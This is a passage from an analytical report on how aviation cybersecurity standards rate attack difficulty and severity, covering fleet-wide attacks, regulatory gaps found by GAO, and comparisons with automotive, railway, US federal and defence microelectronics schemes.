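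Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores to 60% of the controls and were within one level on 96.7%. The paper treats these small differences as unlikely to dominate its results. In the aviation matrix, however, a one-level difference can turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one.

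People's own ratings also change over time. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a survey of 196 users of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale for the severity of software flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 changed a severity rating. CVSS doesn't measure only difficulty, but its users answer similar questions about how an attack works.

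In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 security experts ranked ways of attacking a system. Their individual opinions varied widely, but combining them gave a more consistent answer. A consistent answer can still be wrong, especially if everyone on the panel has the same interest in it. Julian Talbot (2018) warns that risk matrices can produce misleading ratings when used by people who are inexperienced or biased, or who have an agenda. The regulator's review matters because an aircraft manufacturer scores its own design and pays for every extra security measure.

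Esche and colleagues recommend describing threats precisely, giving assessors reference attacks with worked scores, and requiring a written reason for every score. They claim only that this would provide enough documentation to argue about a score properly, not that it would produce uniform results. All three measures would suit ED-203A.

### Scores go out of date

Once someone has worked out how to carry out an attack, others can copy it. Breier and Hou show how much this matters using the points in ISO/SAE 21434, the main cybersecurity standard for cars. Its scale belongs to the same family, and a higher total means a less feasible attack. Their example is an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a car computer's check on its own software at start-up or during an update.

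| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Window | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with their own unit | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower, with their own unit | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a repair workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower with brief, secret access to someone else's car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 21 | Low |

The same attack can receive any of the four ratings. Publishing the method lowers the score from 27 to 11 without changing the car's computer. The whole drop comes from the time score, because someone following the published method needs about a week instead of months.

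AI systems that find flaws and write attack code can have a similar effect even if no one publishes the attack. Suppose such a system cut the first attacker's search to a month and let a proficient person do an expert's work. On Breier and Hou's scale, the time score would fall to 4 and the expertise score to 3. With 4 for equipment, the total would again be 11. The system would help much less with obtaining special equipment or getting near the target.

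In the earlier airliner example, the points for execution are the most exposed to better attack tools. With both the signature check and the guarded switch, the attack scored 25 on an invented scale, where the minimum for a catastrophic condition was 24. If better tools took two points off the execution score, the total would fall to 23 and the design would no longer be acceptable. The points the switch adds for window of opportunity would remain, because software cannot close a physical switch from the cabin.

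Breier and Hou would account for some of this decay in the first rating. Under their rules, assessors assume that later attackers already know the method, unless evidence shows that an attacker must repeat the research for every unit. Assessors also give no points for resistance that nobody has tested to the required standard, or for obscurity, because an attacker can buy a spare unit and study it. An airliner may fly for more than 20 years, so a rating based on the first attacker's difficulty is likely to become outdated while the aeroplane is still in service.

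#### What reassessment can repair

EASA expects manufacturers to keep assessing threats that their original risk assessment didn't foresee. If a new threat makes a risk unacceptable, the manufacturer should tell operators and the authority what has to be done. This works reasonably well when a researcher publishes an attack or a supplier reports a flaw, because someone can then rescore the affected scenarios and design a fix.

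The skill an attack requires may fall so slowly that it never looks like a new threat, and AMC 20-42 gives no interval for repeating the assessment. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed, even though a new assessor would give the design a lower score. Rescoring on fixed dates would help, particularly for designs that passed by one or two points.

Rescoring cannot help when an attacker keeps a method secret. It also leaves aeroplanes exposed after a problem is discovered until a fix is installed, which might take a long time across many airlines. According to GAO, a 2024 law requires the FAA to establish a process and timeline for regularly screening aircraft software for signs of compromise. Screening might reveal a secret attack that has already left traces, but it doesn't change estimates of how hard the next attack would be.

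### What would count as validation

GAO reported in July 2026 that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, and it had made a similar statement about airliners' systems in October 2020. This record is little evidence that the difficulty scores are accurate. The FAA handles about 16 million flights a year, but the record's value as evidence depends on how many times somebody seriously tried to attack one. If nobody tried, a badly protected aeroplane would have the same record as a well protected one.

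Records of failed attempts would therefore be more informative than more years without a successful attack. Collecting them would require aircraft that can detect and log an attempt, which older systems often can't do, and operators willing to report it. Even then, the records would include only the attempts that were detected.

Regulators could test the scoring method without waiting for an attack by giving several independent teams the same aircraft design, letting each find its own threat scenarios, and comparing which risks they accept. Esche and colleagues' comparison is a model for this, and their group was running a second round with the improved instructions. If teams using ED-203A reached different decisions about the same design, regulators would know that the result depends too much on who does the scoring.

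Assessors could agree on scores that are wrong, so a second experiment would compare the scores with actual attacks by testers. Manufacturers already have to pay for refutation, so they could record the scores before testing starts, then record how long each attack took, what skills and equipment it needed, and whether it worked. Pooled across companies, these records would show whether measures with higher scores take longer to defeat. In Breier and Hou's review of ten published attacks on car components, seven included a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. This is weak evidence, because researchers choose what to attack and publish their successes, but it is some reason to check whether assessors give too many points for strong cryptography and look too little at the ways around it.

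Such tests would be most useful in the middle of the scale. At the top, where a catastrophic condition must have an extremely low level of threat, testers would usually run out of time before they succeeded, and a failed attempt would not show whether the attack takes two years or twenty.

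## What does a scale built for one aircraft leave out?

Even an accurate difficulty score can lead to a bad decision if the severity class misses part of the harm. The five classes describe what happens to one aeroplane and the people in it, so they don't reflect how many aeroplanes an attack reaches. The rules built on them also leave out passengers' data, airlines' business losses and the jamming of radio signals that aircraft depend on.

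### The same flaw on many aircraft

Rating one aircraft at a time works well for random failures. Suppose a fault with a major effect occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for its class. With 1,000 aeroplanes in the air, one of them will have the fault about once every 100 hours, and the chance of two having it in the same hour is about one in 20,000. An attacker who finds a flaw that all 1,000 share could cause the same fault on all of them within minutes. Accidental errors can do this too, such as when a particular date triggers a software fault, but an attacker can choose the busiest hour. AI agents raise a similar problem, because many copies can share one flaw.

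Minor effects on many aircraft can add up to a serious problem. Suppose a controller handles 15 aeroplanes, and each needs one minute of attention during the 20 minutes it spends in the controller's airspace. The controller is busy for 15 minutes out of 20. If an attack removes the position display from one aeroplane's tablets and its pilots need an extra minute of help, the total rises to 16. If all 15 crews need the extra minute, the controller has 30 minutes of work to do in 20 and cannot keep up with the traffic, even though each crew has only a minor problem.

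Major effects can also do more harm than effects in a worse class. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a major effect raises the chance of a fatal crash on that flight to one in 10,000, and that each aeroplane carries 150 people.

| Attack | Aircraft affected | Average deaths | Highest acceptable level of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major effect | 1 | 0.015 | Moderate |
| Major effect | 2,000 | 30 | Moderate |
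| Hazardous effect that kills three people | 1 | 3 | Low |

The attack on 2,000 aircraft has about an 18% chance of causing at least one crash, and on average it kills ten times as many people as the hazardous attack. The matrix still permits it to be easier to carry out than the hazardous one.

The scale's top rating, catastrophic, covers both the loss of one aeroplane and the loss of fifty. This matters less in practice, because a catastrophic condition already has the strictest requirements.

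The scoring also gives no credit for limiting an attack to one aircraft. In the earlier cabin example, a separate gateway password for each aeroplane earned two points because it made the attacker's preparation harder. Its larger benefit is that someone who learns one password can use it on only one aeroplane.

### Does any guidance address fleets?

The matrix in ED-203A has no row or column for the number of aircraft, and it is unconfirmed whether the rest of the standard deals with fleets. According to EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2019-01* (2020), engine maker Rolls-Royce asked what unit applicants should use for security risk under EASA's 2019 proposal, since safety work generally counts hazardous events per engine flying hour. EASA referred the company to ED-203A. An hourly count would have reflected the size of an attack, because 1,000 engines failing in the same hour count as 1,000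 events.

*Global Cyber Risk Considerations* (2025), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, offers a way to grade effects beyond a single aircraft. It has three separate five-step impact scales. The safety scale resembles the aircraft classes. The security scale's top step is hundreds of deaths and billions of dollars. The third scale grades disruption to air traffic, from very limited delays to widespread outages and extensive cancellations. An attack with a minor effect on each of 1,000 aeroplanes could therefore get a high rating on the third scale.

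This doesn't change how manufacturers rate attacks. ICAO advises users to first consider whether regulators already accept another method, and gives aircraft certification as an example.

ICAO's worked example also shows how easily an analyst can overlook the number of aircraft affected. An attacker intercepts a controller's text message telling a pilot to climb to 26,000 feet and replaces it with an instruction to descend to 19,000. ICAO treats the undetected delivery of false clearances to "one or several aircraft" as a single safety event, rated major, with a target of at most 10⁻⁵ per flight hour regardless of how many aircraft receive them. To keep the example simple, ICAO assumes no effect on air traffic capacity, so it doesn't use the scale that could reflect a wider attack.

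The analysts then multiply a likelihood of 2 by an impact of 3 and a vulnerability of 0.8. The result, 4.8, falls in the lowest of five risk bands, even though the experts in the example doubt that the existing controls are enough.

### What the definitions exclude, and why

The FAA says it excludes passengers' card details because other rules deal with them. This makes sense, because certification engineers have no special knowledge of card fraud.

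Commercial loss is outside the rule for the same reason. If an attacker corrupted an airline's maintenance records and the airline grounded its whole fleet for a week, the loss could be enormous, but the parked aircraft would be safe. John Connolly of the engineering company Atkins objected to this limit in 2019, arguing that an attack can deny or degrade what an aircraft is supposed to do and that the proposal discussed only safety. EASA marked his comment "noted", meaning that it acknowledged the point without changing the text. The FAA's 2024 proposal would require mitigation as necessary for "safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness", but the duty to protect would still arise only where an attack could harm safety.

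The FAA also excludes physical tampering, such as improper maintenance, contaminated fuel and cut wires, and leaves it to other federal agencies.

The FAA classes jamming as a physical attack and gives no separate reason. A likely reason is that a jammer never gains access to the aircraft. It drowns out a signal on its way there, and a manufacturer cannot stop someone on the ground from transmitting. Spoofing, which imitates a genuine signal, is harder to place because the aircraft accepts the false data.

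### What GAO found outside the boundary

In September 2026 GAO published an audit of the threats to aircraft radio signals. The FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats to American airspace and international routes, but it hadn't completed the assessments needed to deal with them. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* reports that the FAA had no formal risk assessment for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO examined.

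The FAA also has no defined way to detect all such threats as they happen, although tools for continuous monitoring exist. It can therefore investigate only after somebody reports a problem. Officials told the auditors that budget constraints were a key obstacle, according to GAO's public summary, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*.

The same summary describes a 2022 spoofing attack near Dallas that confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots used ground-based navigation and radar guidance instead. The safety effect on most of those flights was probably minor at most, even though the effect across the airport was large. Also in 2022, jamming at Denver made aircraft navigation less accurate and affected onboard safety systems.

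On 14 May 2026, two pilots and two flight nurses died when their air ambulance crashed in New Mexico while the American military was jamming GPS. AVweb reports that the crew had lost GPS and asked controllers for headings, and that three other aircraft had also lost it. Investigators haven't determined the cause. Even if the jamming contributed, a rule about malicious interference wouldn't have covered it, because the military was responsible for it.

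GAO's findings on text messages are harder to reconcile with the boundary. Pilots, controllers and airlines exchange messages over two systems that lack common encryption safeguards and have weak checks on who sent a message. An attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a clearance. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71409* (2026), a public vulnerability notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar weakness that could let a rogue ground station insert controller messages because the data link doesn't authenticate them. It rates the flaw as high on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

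A forged message seems to fit the definition of an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction, and it isn't jamming. But a manufacturer cannot fix the problem alone, because an aeroplane can check a controller's signature only if the ground system sends one. In the Arizona Daily Star's *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*, Senator Ron Wyden blames the FAA for not requiring the industry to use secure communications. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations, which include stronger authentication for both message systems.

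Two months earlier, GAO had found that the FAA's certification process for avionics matched all the key practices GAO had identified. The two audits suggest that the FAA manages risks better inside the certification boundary than outside it, but they don't show that the boundary caused the weaknesses. Adding jamming to the certification rule wouldn't have given the FAA monitoring equipment, although it might have required manufacturers to show how an aircraft detects and copes with a lost or false signal.

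### How Part-IS sets acceptable risk

Much of what certification leaves out falls under Part-IS, the EU's information security rules for aviation organisations and the authorities that oversee them. The rules cover any role, process or information system that could affect safety, including those of airlines, airports and air traffic services. An organisation has to map its systems and its data exchanges with others, identify threat scenarios and decide whether each risk is acceptable.

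EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Annex II (Part-IS.I.OR)* (2023) describes how to make that decision. An organisation derives its limits for security risks from its safety assessments. It may grade severity as follows:

- High severity means that someone dies or suffers a serious injury, or that an aircraft is damaged, missing or inaccessible.
- Moderate severity means an incident that affects or could affect safe operation.
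- Low severity means a negligible effect on safety.

The organisation also rates each scenario's potential to occur as high if similar attacks have occurred many times, medium if one may have occurred, and low if the attack is possible in theory but has no known precedent. EASA's example matrix combines this rating with severity to show how likely a scenario of each severity may be before the organisation has to attach conditions or reject the risk.

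| Severity | Organisation can accept the risk outright | Organisation can accept it with conditions | Organisation has to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | If the potential is low or medium | If the potential is high | Never |
| Moderate | If the potential is low | If the potential is medium | If the potential is high |
| High | Never | If the potential is low | If the potential is medium or high |

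The severity grades are coarser than the aircraft classes. One serious injury and the loss of an airliner are both high.

This matrix is more cautious than the one for aircraft in two respects, though. ED-203A accepts a minor threat condition however easy the attack is, while EASA's example accepts a likely attack only under certain conditions, even if its safety effect is negligible. Those conditions could apply to some easy attacks that an outsider can repeat on many aircraft. ED-203A also accepts a catastrophic condition once the level of threat is extremely low. Under Part-IS, an organisation facing a comparable risk should reassess the likelihood promptly, check that it stays low, and be ready to detect the attack early and respond.

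When managers accept a risk conditionally, they usually do so for a short period or in return for a commitment to reduce it by a set date. The weakness is that these managers work for the organisation that would pay for the reduction.

EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR* (2025), an update to the guidance for authorities, describes the link to safety in more detail. The safety team sets a target likelihood for a successful compromise, which is stricter when the possible consequence is more severe. The security team estimates the likelihood it can achieve and reports any new hazards or weakened safety barriers. The two teams repeat this exchange until the estimate meets the target, and they also have to consider how uncertain the estimate is.

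Part-IS therefore brings back the likelihood of attack, which ED-203A had replaced with the difficulty of attack. The same objection applies, that nobody can check the estimate against a long record. A system could get a low likelihood rating just because nobody has attacked it, though EASA also suggests looking at its protections, its exposure and the attackers' capability.

Part-IS doesn't clearly solve the fleet problem either. Its highest severity grade is for an occurrence with an aircraft, whether one aircraft is involved or many. An organisation may also treat a certified product as already covered if the certificate is valid and the organisation follows the manufacturer's security instructions. An airline with 200 identical airliners could then rely on an assessment that considered only one of them.

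American operators have a more limited duty under the FAA's scheme. Each uses the manufacturer's guidance to develop an Aircraft Network Security Program, which is meant to keep the certified protections working during software loading and data transfers. An operator could use the programme to notice a problem that recurs across its fleet, but the programme is based on protections the manufacturer chose for a single aircraft.

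### The 2019 objections: cost and scope

EASA received 287 comments from 32 organisations and individuals on its 2019 proposal. Most supported it. The Swiss aviation authority, FOCA, supported the aim but disagreed with EASA's expectation that there would be no economic drawbacks. It said companies would need training and new procedures, and a company modifying an aircraft might struggle to get data from the original manufacturer. FOCA warned that the cost could prevent changes that would improve safety.

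FOCA proposed introducing the rules in three steps, starting with new large aeroplanes, large helicopters and engines. EASA accepted the general comment and promised to reflect it better in the explanatory note to its decision. But the decision it published in July 2020 covered small aeroplanes and helicopters as well as airliners.

The strongest protest, a comment filed under the FAA's name, was about helicopters. It called the airliner-style requirements "massive" and "cost prohibitive" and asked EASA to gain experience through individual projects first. The FAA also commented that one set of guidance for every product could be either inadequate or excessive. These objections help explain why the two agencies treat helicopters differently. A fleet rule would face similar objections, since its extra work would fall on the same companies.

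FOCA also pointed out that some small aircraft and helicopters need very precise information and have little room for error, so a system's function may matter more than the aircraft's size. This is a reason to base the effort on severity, as the scale does, but without automatically requiring less for small aircraft.

FOCA complained that the proposal overlapped with the one that became Part-IS, which EASA hadn't yet published, so commenters could see only half of the scheme. EASA denied any overlap, because one proposal covered products and the other covered organisations. When the UK's aviation authority asked for competence standards for the staff who check compliance, EASA used the same division and said the second proposal would deal with them. But neither proposal made anyone responsible for attacks that involve both a product and an organisation.

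### Bombardier: acting on aircraft already in service

Certification rules mostly apply to new designs and changes. For aircraft already flying, regulators can issue an airworthiness directive, an order to owners to correct a problem. Transport Canada's *CF-2025-03* (2025) concerned "unsecured maintenance ports" on two Bombardier business jet models. It took effect on 29 January 2025 and gave owners six months to fit locks. In July the FAA sent an equivalent order directly to known American owners without first taking the usual public comment. The FAA attributed the order to discrepancies in the locking features on certain network interfaces, and published it for everyone in February 2026.

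According to National Law Review, the American order affects 1,313 aeroplanes at an estimated $887 each, or about $1.2 million in total. Owners had until 4 September 2026 to comply.

The remedy is a physical lock against an electronic attack, so physical and electronic security can overlap. The directive applies to the whole fleet of affected aeroplanes at once. No regulator has published a severity class for the open ports. At the 2025 committee meeting, a GE Aerospace member said the FAA reserves the term "unsafe condition" for hazardous and catastrophic cases. If that usage applied here, somebody presumably judged the possible effect to be serious.

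A directive can be issued only after a flaw is found. That delay was tolerable for the ports because an attacker would need access to each aeroplane in turn. An attacker who could use a flaw remotely could attack every affected aircraft before the first owner received the directive. The present scale would put both flaws in the same class if their effect on each aeroplane were the same, but a scale that counted aircraft would rate the remote flaw as more severe.

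### Division of work or gap?

Most of the exclusions are a sensible division of work. Data protection authorities know more about payment data than aircraft certifiers do, and a manufacturer can't police a transmitter on the ground. But dividing the work is safe only if somebody does each part. In July 2026, GAO found that the FAA had clearly defined its cybersecurity roles but the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees security at airports and airlines, had not. In September, GAO found that the FAA fully followed only two of eight leading practices for working with other agencies.

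Unauthenticated messages look more like a gap in the scale, because fixing them requires aircraft makers, airlines and air traffic services to act together. Fleet-wide effects are a clearer gap, because manufacturers rate an attack's effect on one aircraft and airlines may rely on that rating. ICAO has a scale for wider disruption, but it doesn't change how aircraft are certified.

One small fix would be for engineers to estimate, for each threat condition, how many aircraft one attacker could affect within a few hours. If the number were large, they would apply the limit for the next more severe class. In the table of invented attacks, the major attack on 2,000 aircraft would then have to meet the hazardous limit. Giving each aircraft its own passwords or keys, or updating software on only part of the fleet at a time, could reduce the number of aircraft an attacker could affect.

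Manufacturers could object to a rule that counts how many aircraft an attack could affect, because they don't know how many they will sell and a popular model would need stronger protection than a rare one. The one-in-a-billion limit for failures doesn't depend on sales. But random failures happen at different times across a fleet, while an attack could hit many aircraft at once. The rule could also use broad bands, such as one aircraft, several or most of the fleet, so that manufacturers wouldn't need a sales forecast.

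## How do other industries decide how much security a system needs?

In aviation, the severity class determines how hard an attack has to be and the security assurance level (SAL) of the protections against it. Carmakers, railways and American government departments use other methods to decide how much security a system needs. Some rate the harm, as aviation does, and others start with the attacker. They also differ on whether a higher rating should mean stronger protection or better evidence that the protection works.

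### Road vehicles: four kinds of harm

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to assess cybersecurity risks before regulators approve a new type of vehicle. According to Stroud's *PAS 11281* (2026), the regulation has covered every new vehicle in the EU since July 2024. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard that Breier and Hou's feasibility scores are based on, provides a method for the assessment.

In the car industry, an analyst describes the harm an attack could do to road users and grades it as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, money, operation of the vehicle and privacy. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that analysts have to derive the safety grade from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for accidental failures. Carmakers therefore reuse their failure scale for attacks, much as aviation does, but add three other scales.

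The extra scales bring more systems into the analysis. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, a carmaker has to rate the theft of card details for its financial and privacy effects, even if the thief could not interfere with the brakes.

The analyst then combines the impact with the attack's feasibility to get a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact with high feasibility gives 5, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). A moderate impact with high feasibility gives 3, and so does a severe impact with low feasibility.

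Those values aren't pass-or-fail results. The manufacturer can avoid, reduce, share or keep a risk, and if it keeps one because of an assumption, it records its reasons. An aircraft manufacturer has less freedom because it must reduce any risk that is unacceptable under the aviation matrix.

#### Assurance levels for cars

ISO/SAE 21434 also describes cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which set how thoroughly engineers do the security work. The levels are in an optional annex, and a company must meet the standard's other requirements whether or not it uses them. During drafting, Semiconductor Engineering's *Cybersecurity risks in automotive electronics* reported that the committee was still arguing about the levels.

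In the annex's example, the CAL depends on the impact and the attack vector, which is whether the attacker can work over a network, from nearby, through local access or only by touching the hardware. Each security goal, such as preventing false braking commands, has a CAL. According to *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025), each requirement inherits the CAL of its goal, and engineers develop each component to the highest CAL among its requirements.

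The risk value does not affect the CAL. *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025) explains that CALs should rest on stable factors, because risk can change over time. If a researcher published an easy way to carry out an attack, the attack's feasibility rating would rise but the CAL would stay the same. SALs are similarly stable because they follow from the severity class.

The draft of PAS 8475, which develops the idea further, reduces the four CALs to three. It also introduces targeted attack feasibility, which is how feasible an attack may still be after designers add protections. In Lightman's example, a customer buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The customer asks the supplier to reduce the feasibility of attacks through the communication path to medium, without having to reveal the rest of the customer's design.

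Targeted attack feasibility corresponds to how difficult an aircraft manufacturer must make an attack, and the CAL corresponds to the SAL. In aviation, the severity class sets a minimum for both. The car draft makes targeted attack feasibility purely informative, so a customer can ask for strong evidence about a weak protection. Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected publication date, but the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), still lists a draft dated July.

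#### The trouble with the attack vector

For an attack that needs physical access, the annex's example assigns CAL1 if the impact is moderate or major and CAL2 if it is severe, the lowest level for each impact. Breier and Hou object that the attack vector doesn't measure how well a particular component resists such an attack. Someone can buy a spare part, open it in a laboratory and extract a key that works on every car of that model.

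One proposal for vehicle security bases the evidence a supplier has to provide partly on how far an attack's result extends. If the impact is major or severe but the attack affects only one vehicle, the supplier has to provide documented evidence, such as an evaluation summary. If the attack exposes a secret that many vehicles share, or defeats a check that other protections depend on, the supplier has to provide test results that the risk team can review. A published attack on the same family of components also raises the requirement from documents to tests.

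This is one way to address the problem of fleets, which ED-203A's matrix leaves out. It gives carmakers a reason to use a different key in each vehicle, because the attack then counts as local. But it is a proposal by two researchers. It also changes the evidence a supplier must provide without setting a stricter limit on risk.

### Industrial control: choosing the attacker

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for the control systems of factories, power plants and railways. Its security levels, from 1 to 4, describe how capable an attacker the system should resist. The *(Cyber) Security Guideline* (2023), by the European railway groups EUG, EULYNX, OCORA and RCA, combines the attacker's knowledge and resources as follows.

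| Attacker's knowledge | Low resources | Moderate resources | Extended resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Specific | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A railway lists the attackers it might face. Hackers, activists and criminal gangs rate 3, while terrorist organisations and governments rate 4. The railway may then exclude some of them. For example, the operator of a small line that isn't critical infrastructure might decide that no government would bother to attack it. The attackers left on the list determine the highest security level the railway will aim for.

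Analysts next sort the threats into seven groups, which cover identification, control of use, integrity, confidentiality, data flow, response to events and availability. They give each threat an initial level based on its impact, subtract one if the attacker would have to enter the site physically, and lower any level above the ceiling. The highest level in each group becomes the group's target. A system's seven targets might be 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 3, and analysts use each one to select the measures for its group. One identification measure, for example, applies only at level 3 and above.

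The engineers then assess the risk with those measures in place. If the risk is still one step above the target, the railway may accept it for reasons such as cost or technical limits, but must record the reason. If the risk is more than one step above, the engineers have to add protection.

The ceiling combines the highest knowledge and the highest resources on the list, even if they belong to different attackers. An insider with extended knowledge and low resources rates 3, as does a criminal gang with specific knowledge and moderate resources. Together they produce extended knowledge with moderate resources, which rates 4, although no attacker on the list has both. The railway groups advise treating insiders differently anyway, because someone who already has access can get past many of the standard's measures.

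A more serious weakness is that excluding an attacker means predicting what people will want to do. Aviation avoids this by rating how hard the attack is, whoever might try it. The railway groups require operators to recheck their exclusions periodically or be ready to add protection within a reasonable time. Still, a manager can understand "able to resist a criminal gang" more easily than a protection score of 20.

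### US government information: the worst impact

American federal agencies rate their information systems under FIPS 199, a standard meant to give them a common framework for security (Route Fifty, *NIST completes new security standard*, 2003). An agency considers what would happen if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rates each loss as low, moderate or high. The standard, published by the US standards agency NIST as *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, defines a low impact as a "limited adverse effect" on the agency's operations, its assets or individuals. A moderate impact is serious, and a high impact is severe or catastrophic.

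*Selecting security control baselines* gives the result as a formula:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

SC stands for security category. The agency rates the whole system by the worst of the three impacts, called the high water mark. That rating determines which of three baselines, or standard sets of security controls, applies. The low baseline has 149 controls, and each higher baseline adds to the one below it, according to *NIST 800-53 Data Classification* (2026), a guide from the software vendor SaltyCloud.

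The agency doesn't have to estimate who might attack or how hard an attack would be. That makes the method quick and easy to check, but two systems with the same impact start from the same controls even if foreign spies are interested in only one of them.

The high water mark can also require unnecessary work. A public weather service that needs high integrity but holds no confidential data still gets the high baseline, including its controls for protecting secrets. Agencies can adjust the baseline to suit their circumstances. For national security systems, they keep the three ratings separate, as in moderate-moderate-high, and choose controls accordingly.

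### US defence microelectronics: from consequence to attacker

The US Department of Defense worries that an adversary could tamper with a custom chip while somebody designs, makes or ships it. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), from the American signals intelligence agency, sets three levels of assurance (LoA) for such chips:

- LoA1 is for systems whose failure would meaningfully reduce the government's capability, or whose subversion could harm American people, property or interests, while essential military functions remained available.
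- LoA2 is for systems whose failure would be grave, but where a backup could take over and the failure would not cascade across many other systems.
- LoA3 is for systems whose failure would be extremely grave, could spread through many defence systems and might threaten the government's existence.

The official who approves the programme's main stages makes the final decision on the system's level. The programme's analysts can then lower the level for less critical components. In an LoA3 aeroplane, a chip can drop to LoA2 if its failure would only partly degrade the mission, or to LoA1 if the effect would be negligible.

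A networked component can't have a lower level than any component it shares an unfiltered connection or a trust relationship with. NSA's example is a simple part that distributes power. It may seem unimportant, but an adversary who controlled it could do catastrophic damage. Aviation's working group took much the same approach to harmless systems that can write to critical ones.

The level a programme sets determines which attacks it must resist. LoA1 covers attacks that need one accessible point in the supply chain, publicly available technology and at most about six person-years of expert work. LoA2 adds attacks that take up to 50 person-years or require a difficult point of access, such as a person with a security clearance. LoA3 adds attacks that need several difficult points of access and a national programme.

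The levels also depend on how useful an attack would be to the adversary. LoA1 covers attacks that disable or control a system when the adversary chooses. A programme only has to consider "blind" attacks at LoA3. The adversary cannot aim these attacks, which may damage whole families of devices. A cheap attack that makes chips fail at random is therefore outside LoA1, even if it would affect thousands of them. In aviation, an attack's usefulness makes no difference, because a crash is equally severe whether or not the attacker intended it.

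NSA is also stricter about suppliers than the manufacturer in the aviation example, which trusted its suppliers. NSA assumes that an attacker could gain access through any one American without a clearance.

For each level, a government centre publishes threats and packages of protections that it has already evaluated. At LoA3, a programme will probably have to work directly with government laboratories or other experts, so it gets outside scrutiny as well as stronger protection.

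The table sets the four schemes beside aviation's.

| Scheme | What is rated | Who rates it | Whether attacker capability enters | What a higher level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (ED-203A) | Effect on one aircraft and the people in it | Manufacturer, with review by the regulator | Not in the severity class or SAL, but in the level of threat | Stronger protection and more evidence |
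| Road vehicles (CAL in ISO/SAE 21434) | Impact on road users in four categories, and the attack vector | Manufacturer, which passes the level to suppliers | Not in the CAL, but in the separate risk value | More thorough work and evidence |
| Industrial control (IEC 62443, railway version) | Attackers to resist, and the impact of each threat | Railway operator or system integrator, with experts | Yes, as a ceiling on the level | Stronger protection |
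| US government information (FIPS 199) | Worst impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability | Agency responsible for the system | No | More controls |
| US defence microelectronics | Consequence of failure or subversion for national security | Official who approves the programme | Not in choosing the level, but the level fixes which attacks to resist | Stronger protection, and more outside evaluation at the top |

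### One dam under two schemes

Suppose a US federal agency runs a dam, and staff control its gates from an on-site computer with no outside connection. The agency considers three threats. A false command could open the gates and drown people downstream. A loss of computer control would be serious, but staff could move the gates by hand. A leak of the staff schedule would do little harm.

Under FIPS 199, the agency rates integrity as high, availability as moderate and confidentiality as low. The whole system takes the highest of the three ratings, known as the high water mark, so the agency starts from the largest set of controls.

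In a hypothetical example with invented ratings, a dam agency uses the railway version of IEC 62443, and the impacts give initial levels of 4, 3 and 2. The agency has excluded governments and terrorists and deals with insiders separately, so it caps the levels at 3. An attacker would have to enter the site, which lowers each level by one. Two years later, the agency adds remote access so that engineers can work from another city. Intelligence officials then warn that a foreign government is interested in dams.

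| Threat | FIPS 199 impact | IEC 62443 level, site isolated | After remote access | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gate command | High | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Loss of computer control | Moderate | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Leak of the staff rota | Low | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall rating | High throughout | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The schemes disagree most about the rota. IEC 62443 puts it at level 1 on the isolated site, while FIPS 199 brings in the high baseline's confidentiality controls unless the agency removes them. National security systems are rated separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under that scheme the rota would be low, high and moderate respectively, which avoids the extra confidentiality controls without a guess about attackers.

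FIPS 199 and IEC 62443 also differ in how their ratings change. The FIPS 199 rating stays the same throughout, because neither remote access nor a hostile government makes a flood worse. The agency therefore already has the largest baseline when the danger grows, but it paid for it earlier. Under IEC 62443, the levels rise as the dam becomes easier to reach, except that the level for the most dangerous threat stays at 3 when the agency connects the gates to the outside world. Isolation had reduced that level from 4 to 3, and after the connection the ceiling reduces it to 3 instead. The later risk assessment also accounts for exposure, so it might still lead to more protection.

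In aviation, isolation can help a system meet the security requirement, but it doesn't lower the requirement. If the dam were an aircraft system with a catastrophic threat condition, an attack would have to be extremely hard whether or not the system was connected. The manufacturer could earn points for isolation, but it would have to justify them, and an attacker with an infected USB stick might show that they were too generous. The railway method lowers the requirement before anyone has tested the isolation, and the exposure rating can then give credit for the same isolation again.

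### Arguing the case without levels

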